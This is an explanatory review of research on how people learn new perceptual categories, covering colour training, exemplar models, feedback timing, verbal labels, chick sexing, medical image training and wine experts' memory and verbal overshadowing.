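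Alexandra Clifford and colleagues recorded brain activity in 2012, after training people almost as Özgen and Davies had. The new categories affected only the later part of the response. *Short-term trained lexical categories produce preattentive categorical perception of color* reports an early effect instead. In that study, 26 people learned new colour categories with names and 26 did not. The researchers looked for a signal that the brain produces when a repeating sequence changes, even if the person isn't paying attention. They found it only in the trained group, only for changes from one new category to another, and only on the right.

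This may be because names have an earlier effect than sorting with keys. To test this, researchers would need to use both kinds of training in one experiment. The early result is also rather fragile, because the signal was significant in only one combination of group, side and colour pair. Wakui and colleagues note that studies of ordinary colour words disagree in the same way. They add that words may influence even an early response, since people may have a name in mind before the colour appears.

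In a 2019 experiment, Lewis Forder and Gary Lupyan played people a colour name such as "green" just before testing how well they could tell colours apart. Wakui and colleagues report that people were better at distinguishing colours on either side of a category border only after hearing a name. The participants had known the word since childhood, so hearing it seems to have changed what they were ready to see at that moment rather than taught them anything new.

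Practice can also weaken the influence of categories. Aizenman and colleagues point out that people with a lot of training in telling colours apart are faster and more accurate, yet often show smaller category effects or none. This fits the category adjustment model, because practice makes people surer of what they see.

### How long a new category lasts

Adults can learn to sort colours into two new categories in an hour or two. In Grandison and colleagues' training, most of the drop in errors came between the first and second days. In that time, people seem mainly to learn a new way to classify colours they could already tell apart, which can affect how quickly they respond in some tasks. Finer colour vision took days of practice and was limited to similar shades in one part of the visual field.

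These experiments provide little evidence about whether the categories last. Grandison and colleagues gave people about 15 minutes of refresher training just before the final test, so they did not measure how much people retained, even overnight. Tan told Live Science that it was uncertain whether the brain changes were permanent.

The researchers also did not test whether people used the new categories outside the laboratory, such as whether someone who had learned to divide green in two noticed the difference in leaves or paint. Zhong and colleagues' test with unnamed shades came closest to testing transfer, but it used coloured squares on a screen.

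The experimenters also had an advantage that a teacher might lack. They had chosen the border themselves, so they could produce any number of greens from either side and always tell the learner the right answer. A teacher using the retinal photographs can also give the right answer, because the patient's sex is on record. But the photographs differ in many ways, and the teacher cannot make a new pair that differs only in the features that indicate sex.

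## Teaching new object categories, with and without labels

In the colour experiments, learners only had to find a border within a range of similar shades. Most objects differ in several ways, so a learner also has to learn which differences matter.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins tested how much harder a category is to learn when more features matter. They used sets of eight objects that were black or white, square or triangular, and large or small. People saw one object at a time, guessed which of two groups of four it belonged to, and were then told the correct answer.

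An experimenter can choose the four members of a group in 70 ways, but these reduce to six types because many are the same problem with different features, such as "all the black objects" and "all the large objects".

| Type | Example of one group |
|---|---|
| I | All the black objects |
| II | Black squares and white triangles |
| III | Black squares and large triangles |
| IV | Objects that are at least two of black, square and large |
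| V | The black objects, except that the two small triangles swap groups |
| VI | Large black squares, large white triangles, small black triangles and small white squares |

People learned Type I fastest, then Type II. Types III, IV and V took longer, with little difference between them, and Type VI took longest. In Type VI, someone who knows that an object is a black square but doesn't know its size has an even chance of putting it in the wrong category.

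People could solve any of these problems by memorising eight answers, as *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* points out. If that were all they did, the six types would be equally hard. Shepard and colleagues noticed that people could state the rules for the easier problems more simply. According to *Finding categories through words* (Zettersten and Lupyan, 2020), this suggested that people might not be able to form such rules without language. Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues reported in 2013 that Type II is easier than Type IV mainly when the instructions or easily named features encourage people to look for rules.

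### Similarity and attention

People may also learn categories without rules. In the generalised context model, which Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s from work by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer, people remember the examples they have seen and compare each new object with them. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* sets out the calculation, which has three steps:

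*d* = Σ *wₖ* × |*xₖ* − *yₖ*|

*s* = e^(−*c* × *d*)

*P* = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

The first line gives the distance *d* between a new object and a remembered one. For each dimension *k*, such as width, it takes the difference between the new object's value, *x*, and the remembered object's, *y*, and multiplies it by *w*, the person's attention to that dimension. These weights add up to 1. The second line turns distance into similarity, *s*, and *c* determines how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. In the third line, *A* is the new object's total similarity to all the remembered members of group A, *B* is the same for group B, and *P* is the probability that the person chooses A.

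Suppose a learner has seen two leaves from tree A and two from tree B, and now sees a new leaf with a width of 5 and a darkness of 8. In the table, *c* is 1.

| Remembered leaf | Width | Darkness | Similarity with equal attention | Similarity with attention only to width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 2 | 8 | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Tree A | 3 | 7 | 0.223 | 0.135 |
| Tree B | 6 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.368 |
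| Tree B | 7 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.135 |

If the learner attends equally to width and darkness, the probability of choosing tree A is 0.446 / 0.506, or 88%. If the learner attends only to width, the probability falls to 0.185 / 0.688, or 27%. The learner's eyesight and memories are the same in both cases. The learner can't tell from the four remembered leaves which answer is right, because tree A's leaves are both narrower and darker than tree B's. Seeing a wide, dark leaf from tree B would help the learner decide.

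The exponential in the second line makes close matches count much more than distant ones. In this example, each extra unit of distance cuts similarity to 37% of what it was. A rival theory, the prototype model, compares the new object with an average member of each group instead of with every example. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* gives the prototype model's formulas, which produce the same two probabilities for these leaves.

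The model helps explain Shepard's results. If people attend only to colour, the four black objects look identical, which makes Type I trivial. In Type VI, every object's three closest neighbours belong to the other group, and shifting attention does not help.

*Ignore Similarity If You Can* notes that a model of this kind, given the best possible attention weights, classifies objects exactly as a rule would. A student who gets every answer right may therefore have no rule to report. Learning where to attend doesn't require words either. *Focused and distributed*, a 2026 study, fitted Nosofsky's model to pigeons' choices, recorded where they pecked, and found that some birds focused their attention while others spread it more widely.

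### Categories with and without a rule

The psychologists Gregory Ashby and Todd Maddox argue that people have two separate ways of learning categories. They compare rule-based categories, whose rule is easy to state, with information-integration categories, which combine dimensions in a way that is hard to put into words.

*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) used rectangles of green dots that varied in size and dot density. In the rule-based version, small rectangles belonged to category A and large ones to category B. In the information-integration version, a rectangle belonged to A if its density, on a scale from 0 to 100, was greater than its size on a similar scale, a comparison people don't normally make in speech or thought.

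The researchers drew the rectangles from distributions that allow more than 99.9% accuracy in both versions. But someone who sorted the information-integration rectangles by size alone would still get about 77% of them right, so a score in the seventies is no evidence that a person has learned to combine the two dimensions.

On the theory that Ashby and colleagues call COVIS, an explicit system tests rules held in working memory, while an implicit system gradually links what a person sees to a response. The implicit system needs prompt feedback because the brain's trace of the object and the response soon fades. Delaying feedback should therefore impair information-integration learning, which relies on the implicit system, but leave rule-based learning intact. *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* describes learning by the implicit system as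 apparently impossible without feedback on every trial.

David Smith and colleagues found this pattern when they gave feedback after every six answers instead of after each one. Mike Le Pelley, Ben Newell and Robert Nosofsky objected that the information-integration task was harder because it involved two dimensions instead of one. They added a two-part rule that put short, upright lines in category A and all other lines in category B. Delayed feedback harmed learning of this rule as much as information-integration learning, which suggested that difficulty explained Smith's result.

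Edmunds and colleagues repeated both studies with students, each of whom classified 600 objects. The table gives average accuracy over the last 100.

| Objects | Category | Immediate feedback | Delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots, first experiment | One-part rule | 85% | 84% |
| Dots, first experiment | Information-integration | 82% | 71% |
| Dots, last experiment | Two-part rule | 75% | 72% |
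| Dots, last experiment | Information-integration | 82% | 70% |
| Lines | Two-part rule and information-integration combined | 82% | 71% |

Delaying feedback impaired both kinds of learning about equally when people sorted lines, but impaired information-integration learning much more when they sorted dots, even though the two-part rule was no easier to learn with immediate feedback. Difficulty alone can't explain this, but COVIS doesn't explain why lines and dots should differ. Edmunds and colleagues suggest that people sorting dots may have simplified the two-part rule to a single dimension, though they might then have done the same in the information-integration task.

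The averages also leave out people who scored below 60% at the end. In the first experiment, that cutoff excluded 8 of the 24 people who had delayed feedback on information-integration categories, but only 1 of the 21 who had delayed feedback on the one-part rule. So delay affected whether some people learned at all, as well as how well the others learned.

People in the delayed groups heard a tone for each right answer and then a tone for each wrong one, so they learned how many of the six they had got right but not which. A total is enough to reject a bad rule, but it doesn't help much in remembering where a particular rectangle belonged. The damage may have come from the missing information rather than from the delay.

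Experiments that add a second task have produced equally mixed results. COVIS predicts that keeping something else in mind should interfere with learning rule-based categories but not information-integration ones. Xing and Sun (2017), in *Differential Impact of Visuospatial Working Memory on Rule-based and Information-integration Category Learning*, found this when people did a visual memory task and the category task in sequence, but information-integration learning suffered when the two tasks appeared together. In *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning* (2025), a memory task interfered with learning rule-based categories of sounds, but most people had tried to use rules for both kinds of category. The two kinds of category may therefore not correspond closely to two kinds of learning.

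Perry and Lupyan (2013), in *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us*, add that nobody has a good theory of how verbal interference works, and that the verbal and nonverbal tasks often differ in difficulty. In one experiment, only verbal interference disrupted reasoning about false beliefs, but when other researchers matched the two tasks more closely, both disrupted it to a similar degree. This is a reason for caution about the Russian blues experiment too, although the experimenters in the dot-counting study did match the difficulty of their tasks.

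Some researchers think one system can explain all these results, and *REFRESH* offers a model of that kind. Teachers can give prompt feedback without waiting for this dispute to be settled. Nobody in these experiments did better with delayed feedback, and correcting each answer promptly helped a good deal when the category had no easy rule.

Whether a category has an easy rule can also depend on the learner's vocabulary. Zettersten and Lupyan give the example of figures made from a horizontal and a vertical line, which differ in where the lines meet. Someone who doesn't know the alphabet has to combine two measurements to sort them, while someone who knows it can see that one group looks like a T and the other like an L.

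### A name that adds no information

In 2007 Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland tested whether people learn a category faster if it has a name. Volunteers imagined exploring another planet and had to decide which aliens to approach and which to avoid. One kind had a flatter base and a slight ridge on its head, and the other had a rounder base and a smooth head. After each answer, a bell or buzzer signalled whether it was right. Some volunteers then saw a nonsense name for the alien, "leebish" or "grecious", which added no information because the feedback had already shown them which kind it was.

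People who saw the names learned faster. In a second experiment, with 75 people, spoken names also helped. Watching the alien move up or down to where it "lived" did not help, although the location gave people just as much to associate with each kind. *Mind Melds* describes one possible explanation, which Lupyan calls label feedback. A name that accompanies many examples becomes most strongly linked to what they have in common, and thinking of the name then brings those properties to mind.

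Later experiments have given this finding mixed support. *The facilitating effect of redundant linguistic labels on concept formation* describes experiments with two types of fish that supported it. In *The special role of verbal labels in concept formation*, Werner, Braun and colleagues (2025) also used fish, and compared written names with movements and with no label. During training, the group with names did better than the group without labels, and by the end it was also ahead of the group that saw movements. But in a later test without names or feedback, it had only a slight advantage, which might have been chance. Names seem to have helped people learn faster, though it is much less clear that those people ended up knowing more.

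Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of ‘Language is not Just for Talking’*, repeated the second alien experiment online with 76 adults and found no sign that names sped up learning. Averaged over training, people who heard names were 4.6 percentage points more accurate than people with no label, but those who read names were 3.9 points less accurate. Combined, the two groups given names were only about 1.5 points more accurate than the two groups without them. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, report the same failure to replicate, apparently from the same experiment.

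Kaicher's analysis treats each person's nine blocks of trials as if they came from different people, which makes differences between groups look too certain. If each person's nine scores were nearly the same, the real margin of error would be up to three times as large, and the gap between spoken and written names could easily be due to chance. Treating the blocks this way also makes changes within each person, such as faster learning, harder to detect. The replication is good evidence against a large, dependable benefit, but it does not show that there is no benefit.

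Names might be useful even if they don't speed up learning. *Mind Melds* found that redundant nonsense names made different people's mental representations of the same objects more alike. This could help when several people need to apply a category consistently.

### Names for the features

"Leebish" names a category without indicating whether to look at the base or the head. Zettersten and Lupyan instead tested names for the features. They asked people to sort circles, each divided into three coloured slices, into two boxes. The colour of one slice always indicated the correct box, with blue for box A and orange for box B, for example. The colours of the other two slices indicated the correct box three quarters of the time.

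Half of the 50 participants saw colours that are easy to name, and half saw colours that are hard to name. To measure how easy a colour is to name, the researchers used nearly three million colour names that people had typed in an online survey. For each colour, they calculated the chance that two of its names picked at random would match. The chance was 67% for a shade of blue and under 6% for a shade of mustard.

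Over 24 trials, people were right 84% of the time with the easily named colours and 68% with the others. To check that the easily named colours weren't just easier to tell apart, the researchers repeated the experiment with red and brown as the telltale colours, which by a standard formula were more alike than the two hard-to-name colours. The gap shrank, but people still did better with the easily named colours (83% against 75%).

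Another experiment used the same figures made of triangles in both conditions, upright in one and rotated in the other. For example, 36% of people called one upright figure a duck, but when it was rotated, the most common name was "high heel", which only 9% chose. The 119 participants were right 72% of the time with the upright shapes and 64% with the rotated ones.

Rotation is a clever control, but it may also make the shapes harder to remember, because a duck on its side is harder to recognise as any one thing. The word might be a result of recognising the shape rather than the cause of faster learning. The experiments were also short, at about four minutes. In the first two, 16 of the 18 people still scoring below 75% at the end had the hard-to-name colours. Nobody knows whether they would have caught up with more practice, so these results too are mainly about speed.

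*Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) found the same advantage in 90 adults and a smaller one in 97 children aged four to six. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words, such as "mauve", did better with the categories built from those colours. This fits the idea that a word makes it easier to form a hypothesis, but children who know unusual words may also be better learners in general.

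These experiments suggest that naming the visible difference between male and female retinas would help doctors learn to sort the photographs, but someone would first have to identify that difference.

### When words hurt

Words can also direct attention to the wrong feature. In *Words can slow down category learning*, Brojde, Porter and Colunga (2011) propose that words make people attend to the features that have usually distinguished named objects in the past, which for everyday things often means shape. In their experiments, names made it harder for adults to learn categories that depended on brightness. When either shape or hue would have given the right answer, people who had learned with names relied on shape.

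In the generalised context model, this would be a change in the attention weights. It could also explain why names helped with Lupyan's aliens, which differed in shape. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* describes a computer model that reproduces both results. In the model, a label raises expectations about what kind of category to look for, which speed up learning if they are correct and slow it down if they are not.

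According to *Categorization in infancy*, infants form new categories with or without labels, but they attend more to what the objects share when they hear a label and more to what varies when they don't.

Brain scans suggest that sorting familiar objects depends little on language. In *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* (2023), healthy adults sorted objects by a single property, such as colour, or into broader groups, such as animals. Their brains' language areas showed little activity in either case. The study also included people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Some had particular trouble sorting by a single property, but others with severe naming problems did not. This weakens the argument, based on an earlier study of twelve patients, that people need a word to pick out all the green objects. People may still use words more when learning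 a new category than when sorting objects into familiar ones.

### Whether category training changes discrimination

In 1994 Robert Goldstone trained people to sort squares that varied in size and brightness, some by size and others by brightness. He then showed them pairs of squares and asked whether the two were identical. He measured sensitivity with *d′*, which compares how often people say "different" when the squares differ with how often they say it when the squares are the same. People can't raise their *d′* just by saying "different" more often.

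Training made people more sensitive to differences in the dimension they had used for sorting, including differences between objects in the same category. Goldstone found very little evidence that training made objects in the same category harder to tell apart, so learning a category need not make a student overlook the differences within it.

This finding concerns how well people could discriminate after training, not how fast they learned. It looks more encouraging than Grandison and colleagues' experiment, in which learning a new border within green did not sharpen people's vision there. But as in Özgen and Davies's same-or-different test, people may have used the new categories as a clue, so Goldstone's results don't prove that training changed how the squares looked.

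In 2012, Kevin Holmes and Phillip Wolff tested whether such effects depend on names. They taught people to sort unfamiliar objects into categories, but gave only some of them names for the categories. Both groups were later better at telling apart objects from different categories, and both showed the effect on the right side of the visual field. Researchers had taken that right-sided pattern as a sign of language, but Holmes and Wolff concluded that the left half of the brain may be specialised for categories, whether or not they have names. Later failures to find a right-sided effect with ordinary colours make any theory about it less secure. *Labels Facilitate Categorical Perception Effects during Novel Category Learning* (Mertens, Colunga and Kim, 2025) reports a benefit from labels. Labels might strengthen these effects while people are still learning, even if the effects can arise without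 them.

### Choosing the examples

A teacher who can't name the relevant feature can still choose which examples to show and in what order. In 2008 Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork showed people landscapes by twelve unfamiliar artists. For some artists, they showed all the paintings in a row, and they mixed, or interleaved, the other artists' paintings. People were better at recognising new works by the artists whose paintings had been interleaved, but most thought they had learned at least as well when the paintings were grouped by artist.

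Sean Kang and Harold Pashler later found that leaving more time between paintings by the same artist did not help, while showing paintings by different artists side by side worked about as well as interleaving them. The benefit of interleaving therefore seems to come from comparing artists, which draws attention to what distinguishes them. Paulo Carvalho and Goldstone found that interleaving was better when the categories closely resembled each other, but that grouping was better when members of the same category had little obvious in common. In that case, learners first need to find out what the members share. These studies tested people on new examples after a fixed amount of study, so they measured the level of performance people reached.

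Exaggerating a difference can help people learn it when it is hard to perceive. In 2002 Bruce McCandliss, James McClelland and colleagues taught Japanese adults to hear the difference between English /r/ and /l/. Some began with exaggerated sounds, which became more natural as they improved. Others heard only difficult, natural-sounding versions. Without feedback, people who began with the exaggerated sounds learned the difference, while the others learned little. When people found out after each answer whether they were right, both methods worked.

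Pashler and Michael Mozer tested exaggeration more widely in 2013. When objects varied in only one way, starting with exaggerated, easy cases made people more accurate during training but not in the final test, so performance during a lesson can be a misleading measure of learning. When the objects also varied in irrelevant ways, starting with easy cases improved accuracy in both training and the test. Exaggeration seems to help mostly by showing learners what to attend to. With differences in colour saturation, however, the benefit faded after feedback stopped.

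In machine teaching, computer scientists have tried to calculate the best examples for teaching a category. The teacher starts with the category and a model of how the learner learns, then searches for examples that would lead that learner to the category. Suppose the true border between two groups is at 62 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the learner always guesses that it lies midway between the closest examples from opposite sides. Two examples, at 61 and 63, are enough. The learner would need about 100 randomly chosen examples to narrow the border down as closely.

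A person might not be able to tell 61 from 63, or might forget them. In 2014 Kaustubh Patil, Xiaojin Zhu, Łukasz Kopeć and Bradley Love therefore calculated teaching sets for a model that, like a person, recalls only a few past examples when deciding. The best sets gave less weight to ambiguous cases near the border. People who trained on them classified new items more accurately than people whose examples were calculated for a model with perfect memory.

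In 2018 Oisin Mac Aodha and colleagues added visual explanations. Their program chose which images to show and, after each answer, highlighted the parts of the image that mattered most for the correct category. It taught people to classify butterflies, Chinese characters and medical scans of the eye. On average, these learners did better on new images than people taught by earlier methods.

Highlighting shows learners where to look, but they still have to work out what to look for there. A butterfly's markings may be obvious once someone points to the wing, whereas the heat maps of the retinal photographs have not made the difference between male and female eyes obvious.

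## How experts learn to see what novices miss

A teacher who does not know which feature matters cannot name, highlight or exaggerate it. Sometimes, though, other people already make the distinction reliably but can't explain how, as in the standard example of chick sexers.

Egg producers want only hens, but obvious signs of sex, such as the rooster's comb, don't appear until about a month after hatching. Until then, the males cost money to feed and keep the females away from food and water. People had kept chickens for centuries before the Japanese discovered how to sort day-old chicks by eye in the late 1920s. In 1934 a Japanese delegation demonstrated the method to American hatcheries, and schools for chick sexers opened in Washington State and California that year.

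Professional chicken sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide. One sexer recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (quoted from Horsey's paper in *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, The Last Word on Nothing).

### A minute of instruction

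The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to work out how the males differed from the females in a published set of 18 photographs of chicks' genitals. Nearly all the other psychologists he asked had failed too. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes what happened when he and Shiffrar consulted an expert.

Heimer Carlson had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. He held each chick in one hand, opened its cloaca (the opening through which birds excrete and lay eggs) and looked for about half a second at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. The researchers asked him to circle the important area in photographs. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the male beads bulged outwards, while the female ones were flat or curved inwards. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that these indicated the sex.

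Biederman and Shiffrar tested whether the description would help anyone else. They asked 36 students and staff at two universities to sort the 18 photographs into nine males and nine females, without telling them which answers were right. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained how to find the bead, using two large lobes near the bottom of each picture as a landmark. The sheet compared the male bead to a ball or a watermelon, described the female one as either flattish or pointed like an upside-down pine tree, and included sketches of each. This group then sorted the photographs again in a new order. Five professional sexers, with an average of 24 years' experience, also sorted the photographs.

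| Group | Correct on the 18 photographs | Expected with an ordinary mix of chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before the instructions | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the instructions | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices who tried again without instructions got slightly worse, going from 59% to 54%, so a second look at the photographs doesn't explain the improvement.

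The mistakes are better evidence than the scores that the sexers relied on the shape of the bead. Before the instructions, novices and sexers mostly found different photographs hard (the correlation was 0.21). Afterwards they tended to miss the same ones (0.82). If the sexers had relied on something other than the bead's shape, novices who had just learned to use it would probably have made different mistakes. In one photograph of a female, for example, the bead points at the camera and seems to bulge, and all five sexers called the chick a male.

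These results don't show that a minute's reading can replace years of work, because the test differed from the job. The photographs came from a scientist who wanted to illustrate rare and difficult types, so the table also gives estimates for an ordinary mix. The sexers had never worked from photographs. With a live chick, they can change the pressure of their fingers and watch how the bead responds. The novices never handled a chick, and they could take their time.

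The experiment has other weaknesses. Everyone who read the instructions was at one university and everyone who did not was at the other, so the groups may have differed in more than the instructions. The researchers also worked out their rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so it might work less well on new ones, although some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

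Those descriptions also suggest that the skill is less mysterious than it is reputed to be. The sexers said they looked at the bead, and some could roughly describe its shape, but none remembered seeing a simple diagram of it during training. They had learned by sorting live chicks and having an expert check their work.

### From 90% to 99%

In the 1960s one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each chick they sorted correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. The instructed novices might have been right roughly 90% of the time with an ordinary mix of chicks, and at that rate they would have lost $2.60 on every hundred.

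The sexers estimated that they took about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and an average of 3.3 years to reach their best, about 99.4%. They said they spent the extra years learning unusual types. One sexer said there were 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand.

Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that the bead's shape is unclear in some of these types, so sexers have to recognise each type by its own peculiarities. This resembles the generalised context model, in which people compare a new object with examples they remember. Biederman and Shiffrar think an album of rare types would speed up this stage, because trainees would not have to wait until they came across a chick of each type.

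A shortage of examples may explain slow learning only for extremely rare types of chick. Two of the unusual male types in the photographs together make up 0.58% of males, or about one in 345 chicks of both sexes. A sexer who checks 960 chicks an hour would see nearly three of them in that time. If types like these took years to learn, something else also made them difficult.

### Training doctors with many short trials

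Medical students also learn some signs from books and then spend years seeing cases. The psychologist Philip Kellman and his colleagues have tried to give students that experience faster with computer modules. A student sees an image, chooses an answer and finds out at once whether it was right. The program returns more often to categories that the student gets wrong or answers slowly, and drops those the student has mastered.

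In 2013 Sally Krasne, Kellman and colleagues reported that medical students classified microscope images of skin faster and more accurately after using such a module. Speed matters because a student who has to work slowly through a checklist may not have time to do so in a busy clinic. But a test at the end of a module cannot show whether the skill will last until the student needs it.

Examples can also work better than a stated rule. Doctors often teach people to check moles for asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour and large diameter, known as the ABCD rule. In a randomised study in 2006, Girardi and colleagues found that members of the public improved more at judging moles by learning from photographs than by learning this rule. Biederman and Shiffrar's rule may have worked better because it describes one clear difference in shape, whereas people using the ABCD rule have to decide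 how irregular a border must be to cause concern.

Medical expertise is also narrow. In 1998 Calvin Nodine and Elizabeth Krupinski found that radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in children's picture books. A 1988 study by Marina Myles-Worsley and colleagues found that radiologists with more experience remembered abnormal chest X-rays better, and that the most experienced remembered them as well as they remembered faces. But the most experienced remembered normal X-rays no better than chance, and worse than people with less experience did. They had apparently learned to notice signs of disease and ignore other differences between X-rays.

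Even within medicine, learning to classify one kind of image does not guarantee success with another. In 2015 Richard Levenson, Edward Wasserman and colleagues used food rewards to train pigeons to distinguish images of cancerous breast tissue from images of harmless tissue. After about two weeks the birds were right about 85% of the time, and they did about as well with new images. With X-rays of suspicious lumps, the pigeons eventually learned to classify the training images, but evidently only by memorising them, because they could not classify new ones.

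### Wine experts' vocabulary and memory

Doctors learn to see distinctions and to describe them at the same time, so the two skills are hard to separate. Wine drinkers are a better comparison, because many drink wine for years without learning to describe it.

Wine experts describe wine better than other people. Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, cite a study by Adrienne Lehrer in which experts used a list of 145 wine terms more accurately and consistently than novices, although the experts also varied a good deal. Harry Lawless found that experts were better at matching white wines to other experts' descriptions. According to *An fMRI study on the influence of sommeliers' expertise on the integration*, experts can later match their own descriptions to the right wines, but novices cannot.

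Wine experts probably don't have more sensitive noses than other people. *Assessing the influence of music on wine perception among wine professionals* reports that there seems to be no difference in sensitivity, whether or not the smells are typical of wine. Experts might therefore taste much the same things as everyone else and just have better words for them. *The impact of expertise in olfaction* describes a similar proposal.

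Wine experts' better memory for smells does not seem to come from being better at naming them. In *Exploring the nature of wine expertise*, Parr, White and Heatherbell (2004) gave 14 experts and 14 novices 18 smells that occur in wine, such as vanilla and mushroom. They asked people to name half of the smells and to rate how pleasant the others were. Ten minutes later, in a surprise test, people smelled all 18 again along with nine new ones and said which they had smelled before. The experts did better, although they were no better at naming the smells or at detecting a faint one. Both groups had better memory for the smells they had tried to name, so naming seems to have helped experts and novices alike.

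In *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts*, Croijmans and Majid (2016) tested how well 24 experts and 24 novices remembered real wines, wine-related smells and household smells. They asked half of each group to name the smells while memorising them. Experts remembered the wines better than novices did, but not the other smells. Naming made no reliable difference, and experts who named wines more accurately did not remember them better.

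However, both groups found the wines very hard to remember. The experts' average *d′* was 0.23, which corresponds to about 55% correct for someone equally willing to answer "old" and "new". The novices' average was −0.13, which is no better than guessing. With scores this close to chance, a real link between naming and memory would be hard to detect. The experts' advantage with wines was also not reliably larger than their advantage with other smells (*p* = 0.108), which weakens the evidence that the advantage is limited to wine.

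The same researchers later published a larger article with two colleagues. They reached the same conclusion about language, according to NOSE's *Wine expert's memory for wine*. Croijmans told PsyPost, in *Wine experts' improved odor memory is independent of their ability to name* (2021), that language might still matter in other ways, since it is hard to imagine training a wine expert without it. He also said that nobody knows whether an expert on German Riesling would remember Californian Pinot Noir better than other people would.

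Perceptual skill and vocabulary may each need their own training. *Expertise Shapes Multimodal Imagery for Wine* reports that students who knew a lot about wine before their course did not imagine its colour, smell and taste more vividly than novices did, and that practical training was necessary for more vivid imagery. *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal* (Croijmans and Majid, 2016), a study of wine and coffee experts, concludes that talking about smells and flavours also takes specific training in language.

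### When describing a taste makes it harder to recognise

If people can learn to recognise wines without learning to describe them, asking them to describe a wine might make them worse at recognising it. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler introduced the idea in 1990, after finding that people who described a bank robber's face were worse at picking him out of a line-up.

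Melcher and Schooler predicted that describing a wine would affect how well people later recognised it if they had tasted a lot of wine but lacked the vocabulary. They tested 39 people who drank red wine less than once a month, 43 who drank it regularly but had little or no training, and 25 experts. Everyone tasted a red wine for up to a minute without seeing its colour. For the next four minutes, some described it in as much detail as they could and others did a crossword. Then they tasted four wines and rated, from 1 to 7, how sure they were that each was the original. Their score was their rating of the original minus their average rating of the other three.

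In the first test, regular drinkers scored worse if they had described the wine. Describing it made almost no difference to experts. It may have helped people who rarely drank red wine, though that result was not statistically significant. Many of them wrote about one or two obvious qualities, such as bitterness, and remembering just those may have been enough to find the right wine.

Among people who described the wine, those who scored higher on a short wine quiz tended to recognise it better. Among those who did the crossword, how often they drank red wine predicted recognition better than their quiz scores did. Melcher and Schooler suggest that writing a description leads people to rely on their words instead of their memory of the taste, which would make recognition harder for people who can taste differences they can't describe.

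But the harm appeared only in the first of two tests, and each condition had only about 20 regular drinkers. The researchers also could not assign people to become experts, so the three groups may have differed in ways other than their knowledge of wine.

*Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* (Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean, 2014) reports a similar pattern in 92 people who watched short videos of fencing. After each video, they either described it or did a word puzzle, then tried to pick it out from four videos. Describing the video raised accuracy from 70% to 90% among people who had never fenced, but lowered it from 93% to 81% among recreational fencers. Experts scored 96% or 97% either way, which left little room for improvement.

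Melcher and Schooler also tried to produce the effect through training, which avoids the problem of comparing existing groups. Some people practised sorting photographs of mushrooms, with feedback after each answer, and others watched a lecture about the parts of a mushroom. Describing a new mushroom then made the people who had practised sorting worse at recognising it. The lecture did not protect people in the first experiment, and describing the mushroom seemed to help them only after the researchers strengthened the training. So there is better evidence that practice without words makes people vulnerable than that learning the words protects them.

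### How overshadowing has fared in replications

Most attempts to replicate verbal overshadowing have used the bank robber video. *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014) describes one carried out in 31 laboratories. People watched the original video, then either described the robber for five minutes or listed countries and capitals. After 20 minutes of crosswords, they tried to pick him out of a line-up. Those who had described him were only 4 percentage points less likely to pick him, compared with 22 points in the original experiment with this order.

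The laboratories had meant to repeat a different experiment, in which people described the robber after the 20-minute delay and just before the line-up. After someone noticed the mistake, 22 of the laboratories reran the study in the right order. This time the difference was 16 points, and every laboratory found an effect in the same direction. The description clearly had an effect, but its size depended heavily on when people gave it.

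It is less clear that it damaged anyone's memory. The robber was in every line-up, so people who had become more reluctant to pick anyone would have scored lower even if they remembered his face perfectly. To check this, researchers have to show some people a line-up without the robber. If they are just being cautious, they will also pick fewer innocent people.

Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes added such line-ups in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. People who described the robber straight after the video were no worse at telling him from innocent people. Those who described him after the delay were worse, and delayed descriptions contained relatively more features that would fit anyone in the line-up. But Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), who recruited 1,000 younger and 1,000 older adults for a study using the delayed procedure, *Lineup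 identification in young and older witnesses*, attributed the drop in correct choices to caution rather than to a reduced ability to tell the culprit from innocent people.

The effect on people's choices is therefore real, while the effect on their memory remains in dispute. Neither result is a good reason for teachers to avoid words. In these experiments, people had to invent their own descriptions, often poor ones, of something they had seen or tasted briefly. The chick-sexing instructions gave novices a good description, which they used while looking at the photographs.

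### An unstated cue or slow tuning

The length of experts' training does not show whether they gradually adjusted to thousands of cases or whether there was a simple cue that nobody pointed out. Chick sexers needed more than two months to reach 95% accuracy, but nobody had given them a diagram. An expert's inability to explain the skill is also weak evidence. Carlson could circle the right place on a photograph, but it took two psychologists to describe what was there.

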